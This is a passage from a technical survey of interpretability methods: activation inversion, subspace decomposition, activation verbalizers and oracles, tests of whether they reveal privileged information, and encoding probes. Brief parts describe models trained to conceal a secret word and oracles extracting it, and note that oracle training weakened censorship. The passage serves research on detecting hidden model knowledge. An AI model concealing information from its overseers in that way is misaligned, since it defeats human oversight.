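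In the second layer, the colon attends to the letter after the bar and copies information from it. The samples for this activation still had three occurrences of the queried letter, but that letter could now be "c" or "m" instead of "g". The model needs only the count to write the answer, and by this point it has mostly dropped which letter was counted.

Huang and colleagues checked this account with activation patching. They changed one character before the bar to alter the correct answer, and stored the model's activations on the changed string. They then ran the model on the original string, replaced its activations one after another with the stored ones, and measured how far the output moved from the original count toward the new one.

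Two activations were replaced one after the other, in both orders: what attention had gathered at the letter after the bar in the first layer, and the colon's activation in the second layer. Whichever was replaced first produced the whole change, and replacing the other then added little or nothing. If the two activations belonged to separate routes, each would have contributed a share in either order. The results therefore show that this information follows a single route, from the letter to the colon.

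This patching test checks where the count goes. It can't check whether the model drops the letter, because the letter after the bar is the same in both strings. The evidence that the model drops the letter comes from the distances between activations.

The choice of the second string also limits what patching can find. Huang and colleagues' first test changed one character, which left the length the same, so it couldn't show whether the model used length. When they instead used an unrelated string with a different count, the position embeddings also affected the answer. Length is a clue to the count because the part before the bar has 3 to 27 characters, and each letter must occur once if it has 3 and nine times if it has 27. The samples' lengths also roughly followed the original's. The model evidently combines an exact count with a rough estimate from length.

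### Adding three-digit numbers

The addition model was trained on sums such as 362 + 405 = 767, written one character at a time. It has two layers with four attention heads each and gets 98.01% of new sums right.

When adding two numbers, the model has to produce the first digit of the answer from the hidden state at the equals sign. Three of the four heads in the first layer bring in the hundreds digits. Each encodes one or both, and together they always encode both. The fourth head encodes the tens digits, often only approximately. In one example, with 6 and 8 as the hundreds digits, the combined hidden state kept those two digits and whether the tens produce a carry. The order of the two numbers, which doesn't affect their sum, made almost no difference. The second layer mostly passes this information on.

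A head's activation can carry information about a digit the head barely attends to, so it isn't enough to look at where the head attends. In one example, the fourth head attended almost entirely to an 8 in the tens place of the second number, yet the tens digit of the first number was at least 4 in every sample. When Huang and colleagues wrote sums with smaller digits there, the activations were far from the original. With a smaller digit, the head would have divided its attention differently, so its lack of attention to the digit is itself information about the digit's value.

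Which digits a head needs to gather depends on the length of the answer. Two three-digit numbers sum to between 200 and 1,998, so an answer that starts with 1 always has four digits. The second digit depends on the hundreds place in a four-digit answer and on the tens place in a three-digit answer. The samples show that some heads switch between these places depending on the answer's length.

#### Why the model makes mistakes

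The pathway that produces the first digit of the answer has no reliable information about the ones digits. This usually doesn't matter, but it does when the tens digits add up to 9. For example, the numbers being added in 347 + 251 = 598 and 347 + 258 = 605 have the same hundreds and tens digits, but in the second sum a carry from the ones place passes through the tens and changes the first digit of the answer from 5 to 6.

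Every mistake the model made was on a sum of this type. In the test data, it got 80.06% of these sums right. They make up a tenth of all sums, so an error rate of 19.94% on them gives 1.99% overall, which matches the model's accuracy of 98.01%. Always assuming that there is no carry from the ones place would be right for only 55% of these sums. Huang and colleagues found faint and inconsistent information about the ones place in two heads of the second layer, which may explain why the model does better than that.

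#### When only the sum is kept

In the addition examples that Huang and colleagues examined, the model usually kept the individual digits, even though it needs only their sum. For example, one head encoded the hundreds digits 2 and 5 separately, and other pairs that add up to 7 gave activations far from that head's activation for 2 and 5. They found activations that encoded only the sum when the tens digits added up to 9. Samples for one of these contained 7 and 2, 6 and 3, 8 and 1, or 5 and 4. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model groups these pairs because they are the ones that need special treatment. Other cases were intermediate, such as an activation whose samples had either 2 and 8 or 3 and 7 in the hundreds place, but no other pair that adds up to 10.

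Whether an activation encodes only the sum can depend on the threshold. The table describes the samples for one head's activation just before the model writes the 7 in 920 + 878 = 1,798.

| Threshold | Hundreds digits in the samples | Tens digits in the samples |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.02 | 9 and 8, in either order | 2 and 7, in either order |
| 0.1 | 9 and 8, in either order | Any pair that adds up to 9 |
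| About 0.41 | Sum close to 17 | Sum close to 9 |

At the lowest threshold, the activation still distinguishes 2 and 7 from 6 and 3. Huang and colleagues say that such readings are consistent and differ only in detail. They are right, but "stores only the sum" then means that the sum affects the activation much more than the individual digits do.

#### Patching the heads

Huang and colleagues tested the routes by patching, as in the counting task, but changed the digits in one place at a time. When they changed the hundreds digits, the three heads that encode them affected the first digit of the answer, and the fourth did not. When they changed the tens digits, the fourth head had an effect. They also tested the routes for the later digits of the answer, and across all these tests, no activation outside the routes they had drawn accounted for more than 5.92% of the total effect.

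The token whose probability an activation raises most is not always the one the activation encodes, so a simpler reading of the inverter based on these increases would have been misleading. Huang and colleagues also coloured each token by how much the activation raised its probability, compared with an activation that held no information about the sum. For 304 + 309 = 613, they gave the inverter the activation that encodes the 6, but the colour fell on the second number. Once the inverter has written 304, a sum starting with 6 limits the second number to a rough range, and the 6 then follows from the two numbers without help from the activation.

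### A comparison with earlier work on GPT-2 Small

Huang and colleagues next used a task whose mechanism was already largely known. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found 26 attention heads that together do this, roughly by copying the name that occurs only once.

For one of the heads that Wang and colleagues identified as copying the name, the samples had different places, objects and givers, but "Justin" was always the person receiving something. For another head, the names varied freely but the repeated name always came first in the sentence, so that head encodes the order of the names but not who they are. A reader could see this difference in one list of samples, whereas Wang and colleagues needed specially designed sets of sentences to separate the effect of a name from the effect of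 its position.

The interpretations differed from Wang and colleagues' for three of the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues had looked at where two of these heads attend and suggested that they pass on the position of a name's earlier occurrence, but the samples indicated that they pass on the name itself. The third head, which Wang and colleagues had linked to detecting repetition, seemed to encode almost nothing.

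The third case may be due to the choice of inputs. The inverter was trained only on sentences of this one type, and nearly all the samples were of that type too. If the head signals that a sentence contains two names, one of them repeated, its activation would be similar for every sentence in the collection. The ε-preimage would then include them all, and the head would seem to carry no information. An ε-preimage can only show distinctions among the inputs in X, so a narrow X can hide what a component does.

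Agreement on the other 23 heads is good evidence that the method works on a model trained on ordinary text. The evidence would be stronger if the people reading the samples hadn't known what Wang and colleagues had concluded. Huang and colleagues report no patching experiment to decide between the interpretations of the three disputed heads.

### Facts in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as GPT-2 Small. Huang and colleagues studied how it completes factual statements such as "LGA 775 is created by", where the answer is "Intel". They examined only 25 heads in the upper half of the model that often contributed strongly at the end of such statements. The inverter also had to be much larger, because it needed to have learned many facts. If an activation encodes only "made by Intel", the inverter can propose other Intel products only if it has learned about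 them. The researchers therefore built it from GPT-2 Medium, which had already learned many facts.

Six of the heads almost always encoded the relation, such as "developed by". Five encoded something about the subject, for instance that it was connected with the Czech Republic. The rest encoded the relation, something about the subject, or both, depending on the input.

The information that a head encoded about the subject was often not what was needed to complete the statement. In one statement about ownership, a head encoded only that the subject had to do with audio. Earlier work by Geva and colleagues had suggested that the model uses the relation to look up the right fact about the subject. Huang and colleagues' findings fit a simpler mechanism. When the subject is LGA 775, some heads make words connected with it more likely, such as "chip" and "Intel", and others make the names of companies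 that create things more likely, such as "Nintendo" and "Intel". The model answers "Intel" because both groups of heads make it more likely. But Huang and colleagues stress that heads they didn't study may still look up the right fact.

One activation also revealed a mistake in the model's knowledge. Its samples were about Canada and included York University, which is in Toronto. The ε-preimage contained "U of York" but not the University of York, which is in England. When Huang and colleagues prompted the model with "U of York is located in", its most likely words included "Toronto" and "Canada". For "University of York is located in", they included "Yorkshire" and "England". So the model seems to place "U of York" in Canada, as the distances suggested.

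Except where such checks were done, the interpretations of GPT-2 XL are hypotheses. Huang and colleagues did not verify them by patching. They also had to use a looser threshold because the inverter often produced too few varied samples close to the given activation. They can't tell whether few such inputs exist or the inverter failed to find them.

### What counts as a small difference?

Huang and colleagues choose the threshold ε after looking at samples at many distances. They pick a value that summarizes the pattern and adjust it if the resulting account of the model makes no sense. In the counting task the choice is often easy. For one activation that encoded a count of 5, the samples with the right count were all within 0.075, and those with a count of 6 began at 0.124, so any threshold in between gives the same result. When there is no such gap, as with the sum of 920 and 878, the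 researcher decides how much detail to report. The researcher could then choose the threshold that gives the neatest interpretation, which is one reason to test the interpretation by patching.

The meaning of a threshold also depends on how distance is measured. For both GPT-2 models, Huang and colleagues used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activations and ignores their lengths. In GPT-2 Small they set ε to 0.1, as in the smaller models. With the earlier measure, they needed an ε of about 0.4 to get the same readings, which they attribute to GPT-2's larger number of dimensions.

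Much of the difference is simple geometry. For two activations of equal length,

‖**h**₁ − **h**₂‖ / ‖**h**₁‖ = √(2 × cosine distance),

so a cosine distance of 0.1 corresponds to about 0.45 on the earlier scale. The threshold for GPT-2 Small was thus far looser than the one for the small models, although both were 0.1. The cosine threshold of 0.25 for GPT-2 XL corresponds to about 0.71.

A more basic difficulty is that both measures treat all directions alike, while the next part of the model may not. Suppose two inputs give the activations (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1). The first measure puts them 0.02 apart, well inside a threshold of 0.1. But a head that reads only the second number receives opposite values. The samples would suggest that the model had dropped a detail that it is about to use. Patching can reveal the error only if the researcher thinks to change that detail. Huang and colleagues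 mention as a limitation that some directions may matter more than others.

The method also requires someone to compare dozens of samples for each activation and repeat this for many inputs and many places in the model. As a trial, Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3, a language model from 2024, samples from the addition task and three worked examples. It found the main information in almost every case, but it also reported patterns that weren't there and wrote "always" when the samples included exceptions. It received only samples from inside the ε-preimage, so it couldn't check its interpretations against samples from outside it.

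### Reading one part of a hidden state at a time

The most direct follow-up is *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), by Huang and Hahn, two of the same researchers. They point out that ε-preimages work poorly when an activation encodes several things at once. If a hidden state encodes both the current word and its position, another input must match on both to produce a similar one. Few inputs do, and those that do may just repeat the same recent words. One kind of information can also account for so much of the vector's length that it hides the others.

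Huang and Hahn therefore divide the hidden state into subspaces, each a separate group of directions, and find an ε-preimage for each. To choose the subspaces, they rotate the space so that each activation has a close neighbour within every subspace. They reason that a subspace holding only the previous word, for example, can take a limited number of values, so many activations will nearly coincide there. A subspace that mixes the previous word with the topic would have many more combinations, so neighbours would be farther apart. They merge any two subspaces that still share too much information.

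They also replaced the inverter with a search through about 1.2 million stored activations from 4,000 texts. This avoids having to train a decoder and avoids the biases a decoder would have, but it can only find inputs that are in the collection. They usually required a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, but sometimes lowered this to 0.7 to get enough examples.

In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn examined the hidden state of the word "a" in the phrase "under a different licence" after the fifth layer. The matches in one subspace shared the word "a", and those in another shared the previous word, "under". In a third, the matches were all at about the 118th position in their texts, and in a fourth, they were about licences and permission. Each of these subspaces encoded the same kind of information for other words too. Huang and Hahn could not explain two of the 11 subspaces at this layer.

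Patching supported the interpretation of the second subspace. In a test that changed the previous word, replacing this subspace alone had an effect of 3.60 on the model's output scores, while no other subspace had an effect above 0.03. Across five such tests in GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative.

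Huang and Hahn also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, which are not much larger than GPT-2 XL. They gave the model a false statement that Max Planck had won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asked it for the field again, so it could either copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". In Qwen, a 256-dimensional subspace of the 1,536-dimensional hidden state was important for recall. When they replaced its values with those from a prompt about an invented person, the model always copied. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, was important for copying. The matches for the first subspace were consistent with its role in recall, since those for one economist's name were all names of economists.

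Patching part of a hidden state risks creating the unnatural combinations of values that Grant and colleagues warned about. Huang and Hahn argue that the risk is small here because their subspaces vary almost independently, so most combinations should be natural. But the independence is only approximate, and they estimated it from ordinary text, not the patched prompts.

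## Do descriptions of hidden states in words tell more than the recovered input?

Working out what an activation encodes by comparing dozens of similar inputs is slow. A faster method is to use a verbalizer, a language model that receives an activation from another model (the target model) and answers questions about it, such as "What country does this person come from?"

A verbalizer is most useful when it reveals something that isn't in the input text, such as what the target model has learned about a person. But on the usual tests, a model that gets only the text does as well as the verbalizers. When the answer is in neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge, verbalizers usually miss it, though some newer ones have recovered secret words from models trained not to reveal them.

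### How verbalizers work

The simplest verbalizers need no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general method. The researcher selects a hidden state by choosing a prompt, position, model and layer, then makes the same four choices for where to insert it. For example, the target model might process "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin". The researcher copies the hidden state of the last token, inserts it in place of the vector for "x" in the prompt "The official currency of x", and lets the verbalizer continue the text. A good continuation would mention the New Zealand dollar, but in one actual run the verbalizer wrote about the dirham of the United Arab Emirates.

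The verbalizer is usually a copy of the target model, so its layers can already process the inserted vector. If the verbalizer is a different model, the researcher first fits a linear map between the two models' hidden states. SelfIE, another method from 2024, works in much the same way.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer instead. Its training data, LatentQA, are questions and answers about the instructions a model has received, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" with the answer "Formal and professional". LIT also gives the verbalizer the hidden states at all positions, while Patchscopes and SelfIE normally use one.

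In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this training to about a million examples to try to build a verbalizer that could answer any question. Only 64,000 examples came from LatentQA. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the remaining 600,000, the oracle had to predict the tokens just before or just after the ones whose hidden states it received. Predicting the earlier tokens means recovering input from hidden states, as an inverter does.

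An activation oracle receives each activation **v** at a placeholder token in its prompt. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher adds **v** to the oracle's own vector **h** at that position:

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ **v** / ‖**v**‖.

If **h** has length 10 and **v** has length 200, this shrinks **v** by a factor of 20 before adding it. Activations from different layers can differ greatly in length, and the rescaling gives them all the same length as **h**.

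### The same questions, with only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalizers need the activations at all. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by reading the input or prompting the model. They first posted the work in September 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

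Li and colleagues used six kinds of factual question from earlier work on verbalizers, with Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer. For comparison, they gave the same model only the input and the question, as text. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. Patchscopes had an advantage because Li and colleagues inserted each hidden state at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn and counted the question as answered if any output was right.

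They then tested whether a verbalizer could succeed just by recovering the text. They trained inverters on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its hidden states at layer 15. A separate Llama model then answered the questions from the recovered text alone. With the hidden states at all positions, the recovered text almost matched the original, with a BLEU score of 95 out of 100. With only the hidden state at the last position, the better inverter scored 13. It turned "is the sister of Percy Snow and Eric Snow" into "is the sister of Michael Swan and Joe Swan".

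The table shows the share of correct answers. The first three score columns are for all positions, and the last three are for a single position.

| Question | LIT | Original text | Text recovered from all positions | Patchscopes, best of 32 layers | Patchscopes, one layer | Text recovered from one position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
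| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

On average, the model given only the original text matched LIT and did much better than Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B in place of Llama, the text-only model scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. LIT did better on the two questions about athletes, and the differences were statistically significant. The scoring may explain part of this lead, because LIT learns to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may not reach the answer within 20 tokens.

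Answers from text recovered at all positions scored within 0.01 of answers from the original text on every question. With a single position, the recovered text did better than Patchscopes on currencies and companies, about equally well on foods, and worse on the other three. When Patchscopes also had only one attempt, the recovered text did far better on everything except constellations. LIT at layer 15 did better than inversion on an athlete's position (0.68 against 0.58) and sport (0.83 against 0.76), although Li and colleagues write that inversion always does better when the verbalizer also uses a single layer.

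These results show that the test can't determine where an answer comes from. Given the hidden states for "New Zealand fifty-cent coin", a verbalizer might recover "New Zealand" and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. Alternatively, the target model might already have retrieved "dollar", with the verbalizer decoding it from the hidden states. The answer is the same in both cases, so a high score is compatible with either.

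The wording of the question can also override the activation. Li and colleagues used the coin example but stated in the question that the official currency must be the shekel, and LIT's output was that it was "indeed the Shekel". Even harmless rewording lowered LIT's scores by 0.044 on average.

### Facts that only the target model has learned

To separate the two routes, Li and colleagues needed facts that the target model had learned and the verbalizer had not. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained the target model on 500 biographies and interviews for each person. The test, called PersonaQA, gives the target model only "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asks the verbalizer about that person.

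There are three versions. In the plain version, the attributes fit the name, so anyone could guess them well. The shuffled version assigns them at random. In the fantasy version, the names and attributes are made up too. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
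| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The target model had learned the fantasy facts. When prompted directly, it completed sentences about them correctly between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the attribute, while the original model never did. Neither verbalizer got any of the facts right.

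On the shuffled version, Patchscopes got 24% of sports and 27% of board games right. But there are few popular sports, and Patchscopes had 32 attempts, so it could have guessed some of them. When Li and colleagues also gave 32 attempts to a model without access to the activations, it got 19% right in each category.

Given activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts, LIT answered with the person's new country 3% of the time and with the country from the plain version 94% of the time, although this target model had learned the new country. LIT had evidently recovered the person's name from the activations and guessed the country that usually goes with it.

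#### What the zeros mean

The zero score on the fantasy version is less decisive than it looks, because a verbalizer that was not trained on the word "zephyrball" would have to spell it out from the activation, which is harder than choosing among familiar sports. The shuffled version is fairer in this respect. A more basic problem is that the hidden states may not contain the fact. A model can store someone's favourite sport in its weights without retrieving it while processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna".

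Li and colleagues checked this with linear probes on a larger fantasy set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. The probes averaged 25% accuracy on people not used to train them. Guessing among ten equally common answers would be right 10% of the time, so the hidden states probably held some of the information, though not in a form that was easy to extract.

They also trained a verbalizer on the biographies of 160 of these people, which taught it the made-up words, and tested it on the other 40. LIT averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. Li and colleagues suggest that verbalization works only when the verbalizer and the target model have learned similar things.

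A further test suggests that even then the verbalizer may not have been getting the facts from the activations. Li and colleagues kept the trained verbalizer but gave it activations from an ordinary Llama model that had never learned anything about these people. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, but LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the second used names that the verbalizer itself had learned. Still, whether the target model had learned the facts made no visible difference to the scores, and guessing among ten familiar answers could explain much of them.

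In another test, the verbalizer did get some information from the target model. The input described a person by their shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is". A verbalizer that had learned the same names with different attributes gave part of the right name in 14% of cases from the last layers, compared with 1% to 4% from layers 20 to 23. In the last layers, the target model was about to write the first name, and a copy with similar weights could complete the prediction. As Li and colleagues point out, the prediction head would show this more directly.

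The experiments show that Patchscopes and LIT, as tested, often answer from the input and their own knowledge, so a plausible answer is weak evidence of what the target model has learned. They don't rule out that verbalizers could do better. Li and colleagues note that they used only 8-billion-parameter models, inverted only two layers, and tested mostly question answering, though they found the same pattern in a few other tasks.

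### Replies from the makers of verbalizers

The original PersonaQA wasn't public, so to address this challenge Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled version with 100 people, using guidance from Li and colleagues. They trained their oracles on activations from the original models, then tested the oracles on copies that had learned the invented facts. With open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbalizer to about 14% for the full oracle. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%, though more varied training data made no clear difference for that model.

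They argue that 14% is better than it sounds because Li and colleagues' probes reached only 25% on a related set. Their target models also correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where chance is 50%. The facts may therefore not be firmly encoded in the activations. But an untrained verbalizer is a weak baseline, since training can also make an oracle better at guessing or at giving short answers. A stricter test would run the same oracle on activations from the original model, which never learned the facts.

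The secret-word tests are stronger evidence. Other researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues asked each copy for the word and gave its activations to the oracle. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internal states. The word wasn't in the prompt, so the oracle couldn't have found it by recovering the text.

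A comparison across models gives clearer evidence for the same point. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a different kind of verbalizer, one trained to describe an activation well enough for another model to rebuild it. The verbalizer received activations from three copies of a model with different secret words. The copies had processed exactly the same text, but the verbalizer gave three different answers, so something besides the text must have determined them.

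These results are compatible with those from PersonaQA. A model trained to hint at "moon" needs the word for every hint, so its activations probably encode it strongly, and the verbalizer already has that word. Neither is true of "zephyrball" when the target model processes a name.

#### Tests that recovering the text can't solve

Activation oracles have done poorly on other tests of this kind. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3 32B pairs of problems, one complete and one with necessary information missing. They then looked for neutral phrases that could occur in the model's reasoning about either problem, such as "That means we only need to", so that the wording did not show which problem the model had been given. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what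 was missing.

In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model wrote it. It kept predicting 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369. This failure is harder to interpret, because the target model may not have computed the answer by that point. The oracle did better when the experimenters shifted the activations slightly towards talking like a pirate. It detected the change while the model's text still looked normal.

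Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle about topics that Chinese models avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, without giving it activations. It sometimes revealed more censored facts than it did with them. The oracle was itself a version of Qwen, so it already had the facts, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that all evaluations of oracles include a run without activations and tasks that can't be solved by recovering the input text.

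In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), including Karvonen and Nanda, accept much of this criticism. They changed the training questions so that recovering nearby text would help less. A language model split a written chain of reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from the first part's activations.

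This raised the oracle's score on their own tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Adding other changes, such as using activations from five layers, raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal and report that the oracles often give made-up answers. One remedy is to ask repeatedly and keep only answers that recur. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Answers given in at least eight of ten attempts were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

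They also argue that some of the poor results come from the scoring. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which makes their accuracy look like chance. On one test of whether a model was deferring to the user's opinion, an oracle was only 50% accurate, but the probability it gave to "Yes" ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 83% of the time. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had used the same ranking measure in their own test of deference and found only 60%.

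A verbalizer can also fail to report information that is present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words. According to an online account of the same work, some oracles could no longer name a particular concept after further training that involved it. The original oracle could still name the concept, and a linear decoder could still find it inside the retrained one. The failing oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers.

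### An inverter that invents less

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (September 2026), Zhao, He and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Rep2Text*, propose addressing the problem of invented answers by deliberately using recovered text as an intermediate step. An inverter first reconstructs the text from the last token's hidden state, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions from that text alone. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can see whether the mistake was already in the recovered text.

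The inverter first learns to reconstruct texts of up to 64 tokens in the usual way. That training treats every token as equally important, so a second stage rewards the inverter for getting the important content right:

1. The inverter writes eight versions of each text.
2. A language model answers one question about the general meaning and one about a detail from each version, and the same model then grades the answers against the original. This gives the scores G and D.
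3. A simple program compares the names and numbers in the version with those in the original, which gives the score A.
4. The total reward is 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.3A. Training makes a high-scoring version more probable relative to a low-scoring one.

The score A is a token F1 for names and numbers, so it penalizes invented ones. Suppose the original contains "Reiner", "March" and "2002", and the inverter writes "March" and "2003". Half of what it wrote is right, and it recovered a third of the original items, so A is 0.4. If it had written only "March", A would be 0.5.

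The second stage raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.624 after four rounds, with Qwen3-4B as the inverter and Llama 3.1 8B as the target model. The best competing verbalizer scored 0.492, LIT 0.475 and an activation oracle 0.423, all retrained on the same data. Training had to compare high-scoring versions with low-scoring ones, since training on the high-scoring ones alone barely helped. However, the same model supplied the rewards and graded the test, so the inverter may partly have learned to suit that grader. The texts also became repetitive, and in 37% of them at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats.

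Zhao and colleagues measured invented content in a test on 250 one-sentence summaries of clinical notes, a kind of text that wasn't in the training data. Llama 3.1 8B was both the target model and the inverter in that test. The "universal verbalizer" in the table is an earlier question-answering method from the same group.

| Method | Right name | Invented name | Age within two years | Right sex |
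|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LIT | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| Universal verbalizer | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% |
| Inverter before the second stage | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| Inverter after four rounds | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| Answering without any information | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The new method invented names in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for the others. The rate was already 6% before the second stage, so the rewards don't explain the drop. The lower rate probably comes from using separate models to invert the hidden state and answer the question. A verbalizer trained to answer every question will produce a name when asked for one. An inverter can write about "a patient" instead, so the second model has no name to report.

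The second stage also made some details worse, leaving answers about the patient's sex no better than answers given without any information. The method recovered the key clinical finding more often than the other methods did, but in only 12% of cases.

Inventing fewer names doesn't make the method a better source of privileged information. Its training rewards agreement with the original text, so if the activation also encoded a secret word that wasn't in the text, training wouldn't reward the inverter for mentioning it.

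## What is learned by reconstructing the hidden state instead of the input?

An inverter can recover the input text perfectly and still miss a secret word encoded only in the hidden state. A good reconstruction of the hidden state has to account for the word's effect on the state's numbers. Two methods published in May 2026 reconstruct hidden states. The encoding probe predicts them from features the researcher already knows, such as who is speaking. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of a hidden state, then rebuilds the state from that description.

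Both methods measure how much of a hidden state the features or the description can account for. But a description can be good enough to rebuild a hidden state and still be mostly false. In one experiment, an autoencoder that started from false descriptions explained 68% of the variance in the hidden states, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. One that started normally explained 70%.

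### Predicting hidden states from known features

Classifier probes can't show which of two properties accounts for more of a hidden state. Shen and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. At the best layer for each task, one classifier identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and another identified the speech sound with 70.3% accuracy. The scores aren't comparable, because the tasks have different numbers of possible answers and differ in difficulty.

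Suppose a hidden state has 100 numbers, of which 99 depend on the speech sound and one depends on the speaker. If that one number is different for every speaker, a classifier can use it to identify each of them. A classifier for speech sounds may still confuse some of them, even with the other 99 numbers. The speaker would then be easier to decode than the speech sound, but would account for much less of the hidden state.

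The encoding probe predicts in the opposite direction. The researcher writes the known features of each moment of speech as a list of numbers **y** and predicts the hidden state as

**ĥ** = W**y** + **b**.

Ridge regression chooses W and **b** to minimise

Σ ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + α‖W‖².

The second term keeps the weights small so the probe doesn't fit chance patterns in the training data. The score is the fraction of variance in new data that the probe doesn't explain.

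The researcher then removes one set of features, fits the probe again and records how much the unexplained variance rises. Suppose the unexplained variance is 0.50 with all the features, 0.52 without the speaker's identity, and 0.60 without the speech sounds. The speaker's identity contributes 0.02 and the speech sounds contribute 0.10. The two figures are comparable because both are shares of the same total variance.

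The rise in unexplained variance after removing a set of features reflects only information that the remaining features can't supply, so the method controls for correlated features, much as conditional probing does for classifiers. But if two sets hold the same information, removing just one doesn't change the unexplained variance. It might be 0.40 with both sets, 0.40 with only one, and 0.70 with neither. Removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, so Shen and colleagues also removed some sets together.

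### What the encoding probe found

The speech data were about 230,000 moments from audiobooks. In wav2vec2, speech sounds and acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness each contributed more than the speaker's identity at every layer. The classifiers' accuracies might have suggested that the speaker's identity contributed more.

The contributions also depended on what the model was trained to do. In a version trained to transcribe speech, the speaker contributed less than in the original model, and speech sounds contributed more in the upper layers. In the top layers of a version trained to identify speakers, the features together explained most of the variance, but they explained almost none without the speaker's identity. Removing speech sounds from the features made hardly any difference there, although a classifier could still identify the sounds with some success.

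This last result may not apply to speaker-identification models in general. Shen and colleagues had trained that version on the same audiobook collection they used for the probe, so it had learned to distinguish these speakers. A speaker-identification model trained on other recordings gave results much like those of the original wav2vec2.

For text, Shen and colleagues applied the probe to about 180,000 tokens in BERT. Removing either the grammatical features or the word vectors that ignore context raised the unexplained variance, though removing the word vectors raised it more. They conclude that BERT encodes grammatical information beyond what the words explain. That would answer their worry that a part-of-speech probe may only be identifying words.

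The evidence that BERT encodes grammar is weaker than it looks. The grammatical features include the word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT receives position as part of its input, and the word vectors contain almost no information about it, so removing these features could raise the unexplained variance even if BERT encoded no grammar. The word vectors also don't fully identify the word. A linear classifier predicted only 62.8% of parts of speech from them, so a part-of-speech tag may supply information about the word that the vectors leave out.

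The number of values in a feature set also affects its measured contribution. The word vectors had 100 values and the acoustic measurements had 25. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors to 25 values, the vectors' contribution in wav2vec2 fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 values it fell to 29%. They therefore trust comparisons of one feature across models more than comparisons of different features in one model. This limits how well the method solves its original problem of comparing the speaker's identity with speech sounds.

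The encoding probe is also correlational. A feature may predict the hidden state only because it correlates with another feature that the probe leaves out. Even a feature that does account for much of the hidden state's variance may have little effect on the model's output, which may instead be determined by a feature that accounts for very little.

### A description in place of a list of features

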